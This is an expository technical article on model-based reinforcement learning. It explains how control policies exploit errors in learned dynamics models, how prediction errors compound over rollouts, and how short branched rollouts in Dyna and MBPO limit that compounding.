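# Short rollouts as a remedy for model exploitation in model-based reinforcement learning, and how well learned dynamics models generalise

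## Learned dynamics models and how a policy exploits their errors

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward. Model-free methods learn directly from that experience and tend to need a lot of it. Model-based methods first fit a dynamics model, a function that predicts what the environment will do next, and then let the agent practise on the predictions, which takes only computing time. But every learned model is wrong somewhere, and an agent that practises on it can learn behaviour that works only in the model. One common remedy is to keep the practice runs very short and start each from a situation that actually occurred in the environment. Whether that works depends on how well the model predicts what happens in situations slightly different from those in its training data.

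### States, actions and values

Hopper is a standard test task in the physics simulator MuJoCo in which a one-legged robot has to hop forward without falling over. At every time step the agent observes a state $s$ and chooses an action $a$, and the simulator returns a next state $s'$ and a reward $r$. Together, $(s, a, r, s')$ make up one transition. *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (Kurutach et al., 2018) uses a version in which the state consists of joint angles, joint velocities and the position of a centre of mass, and the action consists of the torques at the joints. The reward increases with forward velocity, with a small penalty for large torques and another penalty when the body sinks below a height of 0.45.

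A policy $\pi$ is the rule that maps each state to an action, or to a probability distribution over actions. Learning aims at the policy with the highest expected return,

$$\eta[\pi] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away keeps about 37 percent of its weight.

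Immediate reward is a poor guide to action in Hopper, because a crouch earns no forward velocity but makes the next leap possible. The agent therefore learns a value function $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the total discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy. It could learn this by adding up the rewards it received at the end of each attempt, but most current methods use bootstrapping, which moves $Q(s,a)$ toward the target $r + \gamma Q(s', a')$. Bootstrapping is fast, but because the target contains another value estimate, an error in the value of the next state $s'$ passes back to $s$, and from there to the states before it.

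Much of the work on short rollouts trains its policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), a model-free algorithm that Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) set out in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*. The actor is the policy and the critic is the value function. SAC stores each real transition in a replay buffer, a growing archive of past experience, and learns from random batches of it. For each stored transition it draws a fresh action $a'$ from the current policy and computes the target

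$$y = r + \gamma\left[\min_{i=1,2} Q_i(s', a') - \alpha \log \pi(a'|s')\right].$$

SAC can reuse transitions collected by older policies because $a'$ comes from the current policy. The term with $\alpha$ rewards randomness, which keeps the agent exploring. The target uses the lower of two separately trained value functions because a single one tends to overestimate. SAC then shifts the policy toward actions with high estimated value and repeats the cycle.

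Even an efficient method of this kind needs a lot of experience. Haarnoja and colleagues trained a small four-legged robot to walk in 160,000 steps, about two hours of real time, and note that too many falls eventually damage such a robot.

### What a dynamics model learns

The replay buffer already contains everything that a dynamics model needs. Each transition is a worked example: the state and action are the input, the next state is the correct answer. Training is therefore ordinary supervised learning. Kurutach and colleagues minimise the average squared one-step error over a dataset $\mathcal{D}$,

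$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(s,a,s') \in \mathcal{D}} \left\| s' - \hat f(s,a) \right\|^2 .$$

The network outputs the change in state, and adding this to the old state gives $\hat f(s,a)$. The robot barely moves in one short time step, so if the network had to output the whole next state, much of what it learned would be how to copy its input. Once trained, the model can replace the simulator to produce a rollout, which is a chain of predictions where the policy chooses an action, the model predicts the next state, and the two steps repeat from there.

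A single predicted state carries no warning about its own reliability. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, addressed this with a probabilistic ensemble, and many later methods adopted the design. Each network in it outputs a mean and a variance for every coordinate of the next state, which together describe a bell curve around the prediction. For one coordinate, the training loss is

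$$\frac{(\mu - s')^2}{\sigma^2} + \log \sigma^2 .$$

A larger predicted variance reduces the penalty for prediction errors in the first term but increases the second term, so the loss is lowest when the variance matches the actual scatter of the data. Chua and colleagues train five such networks, each on its own dataset sampled with replacement from the recorded transitions, so some transitions appear more than once in a dataset and others are left out.

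The ensemble represents two kinds of uncertainty. The variance within each network represents noise in the environment, which more data will not remove, while disagreement between the networks represents a lack of data. If the five means for Hopper's height after one step are 1.20, 1.21, 1.20, 1.19 and 1.20, the posture is probably familiar. If they are 0.7, 1.3, 1.0, 1.5 and 0.9, the data do not determine the answer, and the networks have extrapolated differently. Disagreement is the better sign of unfamiliar inputs because, as Chua and colleagues warn, a single network's variance takes arbitrary values for inputs unlike its training data. However, disagreement does not reveal errors that all five networks share.

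In their experiments, their method matched SAC's performance on the half-cheetah task, another simulated runner, with an eighth of the samples. Probabilistic ensembles also beat single networks on every task except the simplest. However, they used the model to replan actions at each step and didn't train a policy on it. Training a policy involves a much longer search against the same model, with more chances to find its errors.

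### How optimisation selects flattering errors

A policy exploits a model when it scores well under the model by relying on predictions that are false in the real environment. This requires no intent or elaborate trick, and it would occur even if the model's optimistic and pessimistic errors balanced exactly.

The return that a model predicts for a policy is $\hat\eta[\pi] = \eta[\pi] + e[\pi]$, where $\eta[\pi]$ is the true return and $e[\pi]$ is an error that is positive for some policies and negative for others. Because the optimiser uses only the sum, it can raise $\hat\eta$ by finding policies that are better or policies whose errors are positive, without distinguishing between them. It tends to discard policies with negative errors, including some good ones. The policy it selects is therefore likely to have a positive error, even if the errors were balanced across policies at the start.

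Numbers make this plainer. Let ten actions each have a true return of exactly 5, and let the model add to each an independent error anywhere between −1 and 1 with equal probability. One draw might give these predictions:

4.38, 5.31, 5.85, 4.86, 4.07, 5.47, 5.08, 4.65, 5.66, 4.67

The model's predictions average 5.00, so it has no overall bias, but an agent that picks the action with the highest prediction expects 5.85 and receives 5. This overestimate of 0.85 is typical. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) shows that the largest of $m$ errors drawn uniformly from −1 to 1 averages $(m-1)/(m+1)$, which is 9/11, or about 0.82, for ten actions. Bell-shaped errors are worse because they have no upper limit. With a standard deviation of 1, the largest of ten averages 1.54 and the largest of a thousand about 3.24, so the expected overestimate keeps growing as the agent searches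 more actions. Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the chosen option should turn out worse than its estimate on average, even when every estimate is unbiased.

In the example so far, all ten actions were equally good, so the errors made the agent's forecast inaccurate but did not reduce its return. They can reduce it when they are larger for some actions than for others. Suppose nine familiar actions each have a true return of 5 and errors of at most 0.1, while a tenth, rarely tried action has a true return of 4 and an error between −2 and 2. The highest estimate among the familiar actions will average 5.08. The tenth action's estimate exceeds that in about 23 percent of cases, and the agent then gets a return of 4 instead of 5. With ten such rarely tried actions instead of one, the chance that at least one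 looks better than the familiar actions rises to about 93 percent.

Kurutach and colleagues found that, in practice, policies tend to exploit regions where the model has little training data. They explain that the usual protections against overfitting fall short because a validation set, a portion of the data held back for testing, shows how the model performs on states like those already recorded, while policy optimisation steers toward other states. Stopping the optimisation early helps somewhat, but if the same model supplies the score that decides when to stop, the score still contains the model's errors.

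A policy can exploit errors in the value function in the same way, even without a dynamics model. Q-learning, an older method, updates its value estimates using the highest-valued next action. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) attributes the method's systematic overestimation to taking this maximum over noisy estimates, and notes that the bias spreads to preceding states. SAC takes the lower of two value estimates to counter this bias. An agent that trains on a learned model can exploit errors in both the model and the value function.

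### Two early cases

The best-known example of a policy exploiting a learned model comes from *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018). Its agent played a scenario in VizDoom, a research platform built on the video game Doom, in which monsters across a room throw fireballs. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100, and the task counts as solved if the agent averages more than 750 over 100 attempts. The researchers recorded 10,000 attempts by a random policy and trained one network to compress each image into 64 numbers and another to predict the next compressed image and whether the agent would die. A small controller with 1,088 parameters then learned entirely inside this model.

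In Ha and Schmidhuber's early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that kept the model's monsters from firing at all during some attempts. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving in a certain way. No such manoeuvre exists in the real game. The controller also received the model's internal memory as an input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. This access probably made the model's faults easier to find.

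Their countermeasure was noise. A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model samples its next prediction, and they trained a controller at each of several temperatures:

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The controllers with nearly perfect scores in the model did slightly worse in the real game than a random policy, which scores 210. The top row, often cited as the measure of exploitation, also reflects a simpler fault in the model. At a temperature of 0.10 its monsters fail to shoot regardless of what the agent does, so the agent had no danger to learn to evade. The vanishing fireballs are a clearer example of exploitation, because the model did produce the threat and the agent's own movements removed it. The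 lower rows show that noise can make such tricks unreliable, but that choosing the right amount required tests in the real game. Individual results also varied widely, with a spread of 556 around the best average of 1,092. The episode has since become a stock example, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells it.

Kurutach and colleagues documented the same divergence in simulated robots, where the model learned from joint angles and velocities instead of images. They alternated between collecting real data, refitting the model and optimising the policy on the model. On Swimmer, a snake-like robot in fluid, they ran their method with one network instead of an ensemble. By the end of each round of policy optimisation, the predicted return, which was the only score available to the optimiser, had risen and the real return had fallen.

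Their remedy was to train several networks on the same data, differing only in their starting weights and the order of the training examples, and to pick one at random for every predicted step. Behaviour that exploits one network's error then fails as soon as another network makes the prediction. They continued optimising the policy only while it kept improving under at least 70 percent of the networks. Results improved as the ensemble grew from one network to 5, 10 and 20, most visibly on the harder half-cheetah and Ant tasks. Using the mean or median of the networks' predictions did not prevent overfitting on half-cheetah. Combining the predictions this way produces a single fixed model again, with fixed errors that the policy can exploit.

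### Three sources of trouble

Both cases used rollouts about as long as the task itself, up to 2,100 steps in VizDoom and 200 in Swimmer, and neither experiment was designed to identify which defect in the predictions was responsible. Three defects could be responsible, and they require different remedies.

One-step error is the error of a single prediction made from a true state. For example, given a posture that Hopper actually reached and the torques the policy applied, the model predicts a foot position that is slightly too high. More data or a better network reduces this error.

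Compounding error arises when a model predicts from its own output. If it misplaces a robot's foot, its next prediction starts from a posture the robot never reached, and the error grows along the rollout. Predictions a hundred steps ahead can therefore be useless even when the model's one-step error is small.

Policy shift is the difference between the current policy and the one that collected the model's training data. As Hopper learns to leap, it applies torques and reaches postures that are rare in recordings of its earlier stumbling. Even if the model has not changed, its old test score no longer reflects its accuracy on the inputs it now receives. The shift was extreme in VizDoom, because a random policy collected all the data. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) defines model error and policy shift separately. It measures model error on the states of the data-collecting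 policy $\pi_D$, and defines policy shift $\epsilon_\pi$ as a bound on the total-variation distance between $\pi_D$ and the current policy $\pi$. This distance is the largest difference in the probability that the two policies give to any set of actions in the same state. A value of 0.1 means that no set of torques is more than ten percentage points likelier under one policy than under the other.

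Short rollouts, the proposed remedy, mainly limit compounding error. Each rollout starts from a state recorded in the real environment, follows the current policy, and stops after one or a few steps. The agent trains its policy and value function on the resulting synthetic transitions, while still collecting real ones to refit the model.

Short rollouts do not reduce one-step error, and they do not remove policy shift, since the actions still come from the new policy. The remedy therefore relies on single predictions staying accurate as the policy changes. Janner (2020), in the essay *Model-based reinforcement learning*, says that one-step predictions can be reliable under policy shift and that the problem comes from chaining them together.

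A short rollout does not make the agent short-sighted. Janner and colleagues describe their algorithm, model-based policy optimization (MBPO), as separating the horizon of the model from the horizon of the task. If a rollout of $k$ steps ends in the predicted state $\hat s_k$, the value function still supplies an estimate of everything that follows. Written as one sum, with $V(\hat s_k)$ for the average of $Q$ over the policy's actions in that state, the estimated return is

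$$\sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \gamma^i \hat r_i + \gamma^k V(\hat s_k).$$

Suppose Hopper earns a reward of 1 at every step and $\gamma = 0.99$, so the true value of continuing is 100. A one-step rollout estimates this value as a predicted reward of 1 plus a discounted value of 99. The agent still takes the distant future into account, but 99 percent of the estimate comes from the value function, evaluated at a state predicted by the model.

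## How small prediction errors grow over a rollout

A dynamics model can make a thousand separate predictions far more accurately than it can predict one rollout of a thousand steps. An error in one separate prediction doesn't affect the others, but in a rollout, every prediction after the first starts from the model's own output, including its error. Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019) point out in *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* that this output can also be a "fake" input, a state that cannot occur in the environment. The training data contains no examples of such states.

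*Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2016) shows how prediction errors grow in a small video game called Shooter. A spaceship at the bottom of the screen fires at three targets, each with a bullseye that slides back and forth. A hit anywhere on a target earns 10 points, and the bullseye only adds a bonus. The model predicts every pixel of the next image from the current image alone, and it has the lowest one-step error that this design allows. It can predict everything perfectly except the bullseyes, because one image does not reveal which way they are moving. But a misplaced bullseye produces an image unlike any in the game, the next prediction from that image contains more errors, and within a few steps the model predicts that the targets have probably disappeared. A planner that relies on the model then has nothing to shoot at.

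### A bound for deterministic dynamics

How fast the error can grow depends on what one time step does to two states that start close together. Write the true dynamics as $s_{k+1} = f(s_k, a_k)$. Their Lipschitz constant $L$ is the smallest number for which

$$\|f(s,a) - f(s',a)\| \le L\,\|s - s'\|$$

holds for every pair of states and every action. With $L = 1.1$, one step can widen the gap between two states by up to 10 percent. With $L = 0.9$, every step narrows it by at least 10 percent.

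Now start the environment and the model $\hat f$ in the same state and give both the same actions. Let $e_k = \|\hat s_k - s_k\|$ be the gap between the predicted and the true state after $k$ steps, and suppose that the model's one-step error is at most $\varepsilon$. Adding and subtracting $f(\hat s_k, a_k)$ splits the next gap in two:

$$e_{k+1} \le \|\hat f(\hat s_k, a_k) - f(\hat s_k, a_k)\| + \|f(\hat s_k, a_k) - f(s_k, a_k)\| \le \varepsilon + L e_k .$$

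The first term is the fresh error of this step, and the second is the old gap after the dynamics have stretched or shrunk it. Since $e_0 = 0$, the gap is at most $\varepsilon$ after one step and $\varepsilon + L\varepsilon$ after two. After $k$ steps,

$$e_k \le \varepsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{k-1}).$$

For a one-step error of 0.01 the bound takes these values:

| Steps | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
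|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 15 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 11.6 |

With $L = 0.9$ the error never exceeds 0.1, however long the rollout. With $L = 1.1$ the bound is still small after five steps, but by fifty it has reached 11.6 and become meaningless. If a robot's state has a dozen coordinates that each run from 0 to 1, no error could be that large. To keep the bound below 0.1 with $L = 1.1$, a rollout has to stop after 7 steps, and halving the one-step error to 0.005 extends that only to 11.

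The derivation compares the model with the environment at $\hat s_k$, a state that the rollout visited but the environment may never have produced. Its most important assumption is that the one-step error stays below $\varepsilon$ there too. A validation set of recorded states cannot confirm this. The assumption fails in Shooter because the model's errors are much larger on its own faulty images than on real ones.

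Song, Wang and Li (2026), in *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization*, state the same bound with $L$ as the Lipschitz constant of the learned model. The proof adds and subtracts $\hat f(s_k, a_k)$ instead, so $\varepsilon$ only has to hold on the states of the real trajectory. But $L$ now measures how strongly a neural network's output changes with small changes in its input, including inputs unlike its training data, and minimising prediction error does not keep $L$ small. Some methods therefore constrain the network's Lipschitz constant directly, as *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes. Layer normalisation, which holds the scale of a network's internal signals steady, can also stop errors from exploding.

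### Distances between distributions

A probabilistic model predicts a distribution over next states, so one has to ask how far the predicted distribution drifts from the true one. The usual measure is again the total variation distance, this time between two distributions $p$ and $q$ over states:

$$D_{TV}(p, q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_s |p(s) - q(s)| .$$

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that have no state in common.

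Suppose that, at every time step, the total variation distance between the model's next-state distribution and the true one is at most $\delta$ on average. Janner and colleagues prove that the distance between the modelled and true state distributions after $t$ steps is then at most $t\delta$. (As printed, their lemma bounds a different measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but the proof uses expected total variation.) The bound holds because the real and modelled processes can be run side by side so that they land on the same next state whenever their probabilities allow it. They then separate with probability at most $\delta$ at each step, so the probability that they have separated after $t$ steps is at most $t\delta$. With $\delta = 0.01$, the distance is at most 0.05 after 5 steps and 0.5 after 50.

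Growth is linear here, rather than exponential as in the table, because total variation is a cruder way to measure error. It ignores the size of an error, so once the two processes have separated, the distance is already at its maximum and unstable dynamics cannot increase it. For example, if Hopper's true height is exactly 1.200 and the model predicts 1.201, the total variation distance is already 1. In a simulator without noise, almost any error in a continuous state therefore makes $\delta$ equal to 1, and the linear bound is uninformative from the first step.

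The survey recommends the Wasserstein distance for such cases. It measures the average distance probability must move to turn one distribution into the other, so the two heights are only 0.001 apart. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses this distance and finds that the Lipschitz constant of the learned model is central to multi-step error, so switching to this distance brings back the exponential factor.

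The linear bound also needs the one-step error to stay small on the states that one of the two processes reaches under the current policy, because the proof defines $\delta$ as the average error over those states. Policy shift changes that average, so it can invalidate the bound even for a rollout of one step. Janner and colleagues derive their bounds on return from this lemma and add terms for the shift.

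### What happens in practice

Both bounds are worst cases, so we can't tell from them how fast errors grow in a real model. Janner and colleagues recorded a 450-step hopping sequence in the Hopper simulator and replayed the same actions in their model 1,000 times. The replays differed because the model samples each next state and picks a random ensemble member at every step. They spread further apart as the sequence went on, and the regular wave of the hopping motion became hard to recognise.

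This example clearly illustrates accumulating error, but it covers only one sequence on one task, and averaging may explain part of the fading wave. A thousand rollouts that all keep hopping, but slightly out of step, would also average to a nearly flat line. Whether a policy could still learn from such rollouts depends on whether the individual hops remain realistic.

Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, looked for the causes under more controlled conditions. They built artificial systems with three state coordinates, where the next state is a linear function of the current state and a random action, plus a little noise. A disturbance in such a system eventually dies out if the eigenvalue $\rho$ is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. For each value of $\rho$, they trained neural networks on 100 trajectories and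 tested them on 100 others.

When $\rho$ was well below 1, the error soon levelled off instead of compounding, and reducing $\rho$ from 0.25 to far smaller values made little difference. As $\rho$ approached 1, the predictions quickly got worse, and above 1 they diverged too fast to plot.

The pattern resembles the contrast between $L = 0.9$ and $L = 1.1$, but the two quantities are different. $L$ measures the most that a single step can stretch a gap, while $\rho$ describes what happens over many steps. Take a system with two coordinates and

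$$s_{k+1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 1 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} s_k .$$

Here $\rho = 0.5$, yet one step can stretch a gap by a factor of about 1.21. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the Lipschitz bound is roughly 590 after 50 steps, but the actual error can never exceed about 0.053 because later steps shrink the gap again. So a large $L$ doesn't prove that long rollouts must be inaccurate.

Several plausible culprits turned out to matter less than stability:

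- More noise in the system raised the overall error but did not make it grow faster along the rollout.
- Raising the number of state coordinates from 3 to 81 sped up the growth only because it also made the dynamics less stable. When Lambert and colleagues held the strength of the dynamics constant, the error started higher and compounded at the same rate.
- Larger networks and more training data changed little on these simple systems, where 10 training trajectories were nearly as good as 100.

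These results are less reassuring for stable systems than they look. On the linear systems, a model that always predicts zero did about as well as the neural networks, so a flat error curve there does not show that a network has learned much. Lambert and colleagues also warn that on most of their simulated tasks the error levels off only when the predictions are already useless for control. A bounded error can simply mean that the system's state always stays within a limited region, as they found with the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos in which small differences grow exponentially.

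In most of these tests, the model received the actions recorded from the real system. In a branched rollout, the policy instead chooses each action from the predicted state. When Lambert and colleagues let the policy choose actions this way on three simulated tasks (a cart balancing a pole, a quadrotor and a reaching arm), the error rose about tenfold on all three.

This may be because an error in the state now also changes the action. In the Lipschitz argument, $L$ is then replaced by $L_s + L_a L_\pi$, where $L_s$ and $L_a$ are the sensitivities of the dynamics to the state and the action, and $L_\pi$ is the sensitivity of the policy to the state. With $L_s = 0.9$, $L_a = 0.2$ and $L_\pi = 1$, the sum is 1.1, which moves the system from the column of the table where the error bound levels off to the one where it grows exponentially. Feedback could also reduce errors, since a controller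 that balances a pole pushes the real and the predicted pole toward the same upright position, but it evidently did not help enough in these tests.

The number of steps in a rollout can also be misleading. Using data from a real 27-gram quadrotor, Lambert and colleagues predicted the same number of steps more accurately when the robot's controller ran at a lower frequency, even though each step then covered more time. A longer step contains more real movement relative to the sensor noise. Fifteen steps may therefore be much harder to predict on one robot than on another.

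### Separating chaining from ordinary error

A large error at step 50 may come from chaining predictions, or from a part of the trajectory that is hard to predict even from a true state. Rao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate these two causes for a quadrotor in *SkyJEPA*. At each step they measure the model's error twice, once with true past states as inputs and once with its own earlier predictions, and divide the second error by the first. A ratio of 1 means that chaining has added no error.

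For a conventional model that predicts the next state directly, the ratio passed 1 at about step 12 and reached about 2.4 at step 60 (three seconds of flight), meaning that chaining had more than doubled the error. SkyJEPA, which predicts in a latent space (a compressed numerical description of recent states), reached only about 1.4.

In the first few steps, which matter more for short rollouts, both models had ratios below 1, so predictions from their own outputs were slightly more accurate than predictions from true states. Rao and colleagues suggest that a model's own trajectory may be easier for it to continue than the real one. They also caution that both errors are small at this stage, which makes the ratio sensitive to minor differences. Still, chaining predictions seems to have added negligible error on this quadrotor for rollouts of up to about ten steps.

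The ratio is a poor way to rank models, because a model with a large error on true states can have a low ratio and still predict poorly. The conventional model's position error averaged 8.80 metres over a rollout. SkyJEPA's averaged 5.56 metres with a generic network for translating latent states back into positions, and 1.43 metres with a network built around the equations of motion. More than half of the total improvement came from physics that the researchers supplied.

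### Changing the training instead of the length

SkyJEPA's error may also grow more slowly because Rao and colleagues train its predictor on sequences of 20 chained steps. The predictor therefore learns to predict from its own imperfect outputs, which ordinary one-step training never uses as inputs.

Talvitie had proposed a version of this idea in 2014, called Hallucinated Replay. The environment and the model run in parallel with the same actions. If the environment is in state $s$ after a few steps but the model has drifted to $z$, the training example pairs $z$ with the environment's next state, so the model learns to return to the real trajectory after an error. In Shooter, a model trained this way can still make the same mistakes about the bullseyes but keep the targets on the screen. In Talvitie's 2014 examples, this training made planning with flawed models useful where the standard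 approach had failed.

The 2016 paper gives a theory of this success and its limits. If the environment is deterministic and the rollout policy is blind, meaning that it chooses actions based only on earlier actions, the model's error on states it predicted itself bounds the error in value more tightly than the ordinary one-step error does.

The method fails in random environments. If a coin toss decides which of two states the system enters for good, even a perfect model will sometimes sample tails when the environment has produced heads. The training example then pairs tails as the input with heads as the target, which penalises the model for correctly predicting that tails stays tails. The tighter bound also applies only to blind policies, so it does not cover branched rollouts, where the policy reacts to every predicted state.

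Asadi and colleagues avoid faulty inputs by never feeding a predicted state back into the model. They train $H$ separate functions, where function $h$ takes the first, real state and a sequence of $h$ actions and directly outputs the state $h$ steps later. A rollout still needs the intermediate predictions to choose actions, so a wrong prediction can cause a wrong action, but every later prediction still starts from the real state.

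Asadi and colleagues bound the error in value for one-step and multi-step models in deterministic environments. With a one-step model, an early error affects all later rewards, so the bound counts it once for every remaining step. For $H = 8$, these weights add up to $7 + 6 + \dots + 1 = 28$. With a multi-step model, the bound counts each of the seven prediction errors once, so the weights add up to 7. This is an advantage only if predicting eight steps at once is not much harder than predicting one. They derive that it is not much harder under assumptions about the network and the training data.

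They tested the model on three small tasks with discrete actions (Cart Pole, Acrobot and Lunar Lander). They predicted up to eight steps ahead and averaged the results over 100 runs. The model was more accurate than the one-step model at longer horizons, and the agents trained with it did as well or better on every task. Learning the model takes $H$ times as much computation, but the total running time less than doubled.

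Song and colleagues have since applied direct multi-step prediction to simulated humanoid robots with 61-dimensional actions. Their model takes the current latent state and a block of planned actions, and predicts the whole block of future latent states in a single pass. On 19 HumanoidBench tasks, it achieved the best average performance among the methods they compared. The design also stabilises the gradients that train the policy, so reward scores cannot show how much of this performance came from more accurate predictions. During training, however, the policy must choose the whole block of actions from the first state, without reacting to anything the model predicts along the way.

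## Short rollouts from real states, and how their length is chosen

If errors grow with every chained prediction, the simplest countermeasure is to predict only one step or a few, then start again from a state the environment actually produced. This idea is older than deep reinforcement learning. Sutton (1990) built it into a family of agents called Dyna in *Integrated Architectures for Learning, Planning, and Reacting Based on Approximating Dynamic Programming*. Janner and colleagues treat Dyna as the special case of branched rollouts with length $k = 1$.

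### Dyna: planning one step at a time

A companion paper, Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, lists the steps of the loop. The agent first decides whether its next experience will be real or hypothetical. For a real one, it acts in its current state, observes the reward and next state, and updates its model. For a hypothetical one, it picks a state, lets the policy choose an action, and takes the reward and next state from the model. In both cases, it then updates its value estimate for the state by bootstrapping, and makes the action more or less likely depending on whether the outcome was better than the old estimate.

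Sutton tried this on a 6-by-9 maze with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for every other move. For each real step, the agent made 0, 10 or 100 hypothetical ones. (Sutton calls this number $k$ too, but it is the number of one-step predictions, not the length of a rollout.) Averaged over 100 runs, the agents with a model shortened their path much faster than the agent without one. With 100 hypothetical steps, the agent generally followed the shortest path by its fourth trip.

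An agent can plan a whole route from one-step predictions because value updates connect the start to the goal, and none of these updates requires the model to predict from its own output. After the first trip through the maze, the agent has learned only the last move before the goal. Without a model, it has to walk back to the square where that move begins before it can learn anything about the preceding square, so each trip adds about one move to the route. With a model, it can practise the move into that square, then the move before it, so value spreads backwards through the maze while the real trip is still going on. Halfway through the second trip, the agent without a model still knew only one move, whereas the agent with 100 hypothetical steps had a policy for a large part of the maze.

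Sutton also changed the maze during learning, which made the model wrong. In one experiment, the short path closed after 1,000 steps and a longer one opened. Two agents that combined Dyna with Q-learning found the detour after about 800 more steps, but the original version of Dyna received almost no reward for the rest of the test. In another experiment, a shortcut opened after 3,000 steps while the old path stayed open. Only one agent found it, the one that received a bonus for trying actions it had not taken in a long time.

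If the model wrongly predicts an open passage, the agent heads for it and real experience can correct the error, but a wrongly predicted wall keeps the agent away, so that error can last indefinitely. Collecting fresh data with the current policy is therefore, by itself, a slow remedy for the overoptimistic errors that lead to model exploitation.

Sutton's agents stored everything in tables, and the maze was small enough to explore completely. Their model in effect recorded the result of each move they tried, so its predictions for those moves were correct until the maze changed. For untried moves, the Dyna-Q agents' model initially predicted that the agent would stay where it was and earn no reward. A robot with continuous joint angles almost never returns to the same state, so its model has to generalise from similar ones, and even a one-step prediction can be wrong.

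### The MBPO loop

MBPO keeps Dyna's mixture of real and hypothetical experience but replaces the tables with neural networks. The model is an ensemble of seven probabilistic networks, and SAC trains the policy. An epoch is a block of 1,000 steps in the real environment. With the settings that Janner and colleagues list, the loop runs as follows:

1. Fit the seven networks to all the real transitions collected so far.
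2. Take one step in the real environment with the current policy and store the transition.
3. Draw 400 states at random from the real transitions, each with equal probability.
4. From each of these states, run a rollout of $k$ steps in the model with the current policy, and store the predicted transitions in a separate dataset.
5. Update the policy and the value function 20 to 40 times, depending on the task, on batches from the synthetic data.
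6. Repeat lines 2 to 5 until the epoch ends, then return to line 1.

A randomly chosen network makes each prediction in line 4, as in Kurutach and colleagues' method. In the experiments, the batches in line 5 also contained a fixed share of real transitions, about 5 percent.

Each real step in this loop yields 400 synthetic transitions at $k = 1$ and up to 6,000 at $k = 15$. This much synthetic data makes 20 to 40 updates per real step possible. Model-free algorithms usually become unstable at that rate because they would train repeatedly on the same few real transitions.

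The code that Janner and colleagues released as *Model-Based Policy Optimization* relies on outside knowledge that isn't in the loop. For each new environment, the user has to write a function that determines when an episode is over, for example because Hopper has fallen. The networks learn the motion and the reward, but this hand-written rule ends the rollout. Without it, a policy could exploit the model by continuing to collect predicted rewards after a fall.

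Line 1 also runs more often in practice than the published pseudocode suggests. MBPO refits the model every 250 steps and updates the policy at every step, according to the ICLR Blogposts article *Fair Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Comparisons with Explicit and Consistent Update Frequency*. The article describes this schedule as too frequent even for small deployments on real systems, where a new policy can't be loaded onto the machine at every time step. Although MBPO saves real experience, it needs frequent communication between the robot and the training computer.

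The remaining setting is the rollout length. On Hopper, training lasts 125 epochs, and $k$ rises from 1 to 15 between epochs 20 and 100. At epoch $e$, the schedule is

$$k(e) = \min\left(\max\left(1 + \frac{e - 20}{100 - 20}\,(15 - 1),\; 1\right),\; 15\right),$$

rounded to a whole number. It gives one-step rollouts up to epoch 20, 8 steps at epoch 60, and 15 from epoch 100 onward. A rising schedule makes sense if the model improves as data accumulate, since early rollouts then stop before a poor model can do much damage.

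| Task | Rollout length |
|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, inverted pendulum, Walker2d | 1 throughout |
| Hopper | 1 to 15, epochs 20 to 100 |
| Ant | 1 to 25, epochs 20 to 100 |
| Humanoid | 1 to 25, epochs 20 to 300 |

Rollout length does not follow the apparent difficulty of the tasks. Humanoid has the most complicated body of the six and gets rollouts of up to 25 steps, while the much simpler half-cheetah stays at one. Janner and colleagues set these lengths by hand for each task, and anyone who applies MBPO to a new robot has to find a new schedule, presumably through trial runs that use up real experience.

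### Starting in the middle of an episode

In earlier work, including that of Kurutach and colleagues, rollouts began where real episodes begin. A 15-step rollout from there covers only the first 15 steps of a Hopper episode, which can last 1,000. For the agent to practise a stride that comes at step 600, the model has to predict all 600 steps. Longer tasks therefore need longer rollouts, and researchers often tested such methods on shortened versions of the tasks to keep the predictions usable.

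Short rollouts can still cover the whole task if they start from states in the replay buffer. The buffer contains states from every phase of an episode, so a one-step rollout can begin at step 600, with the agent in mid-air, as easily as at step 1. Janner and colleagues therefore replace a few long rollouts with many short ones.

The disadvantage is that older policies chose the starting states. By epoch 80, half of the data in Hopper's buffer was collected in the first 40 epochs, so half of the rollouts start in states that an earlier, usually worse policy reached. The current policy chooses the actions from there, but a few steps are rarely enough to reach the states it would visit if it had controlled the robot from the beginning. Some practice in recovering from stumbles is probably useful, but it leaves less training on the states that determine the current policy's return.

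Janner describes the choice of rollout length as a trade-off between off-policy error and model bias. Off-policy error comes from evaluating a policy on data collected by a different policy, and model bias comes from using predicted transitions in place of real ones. Each extra step in the model moves the synthetic states closer to those the current policy would visit, but further from real data.

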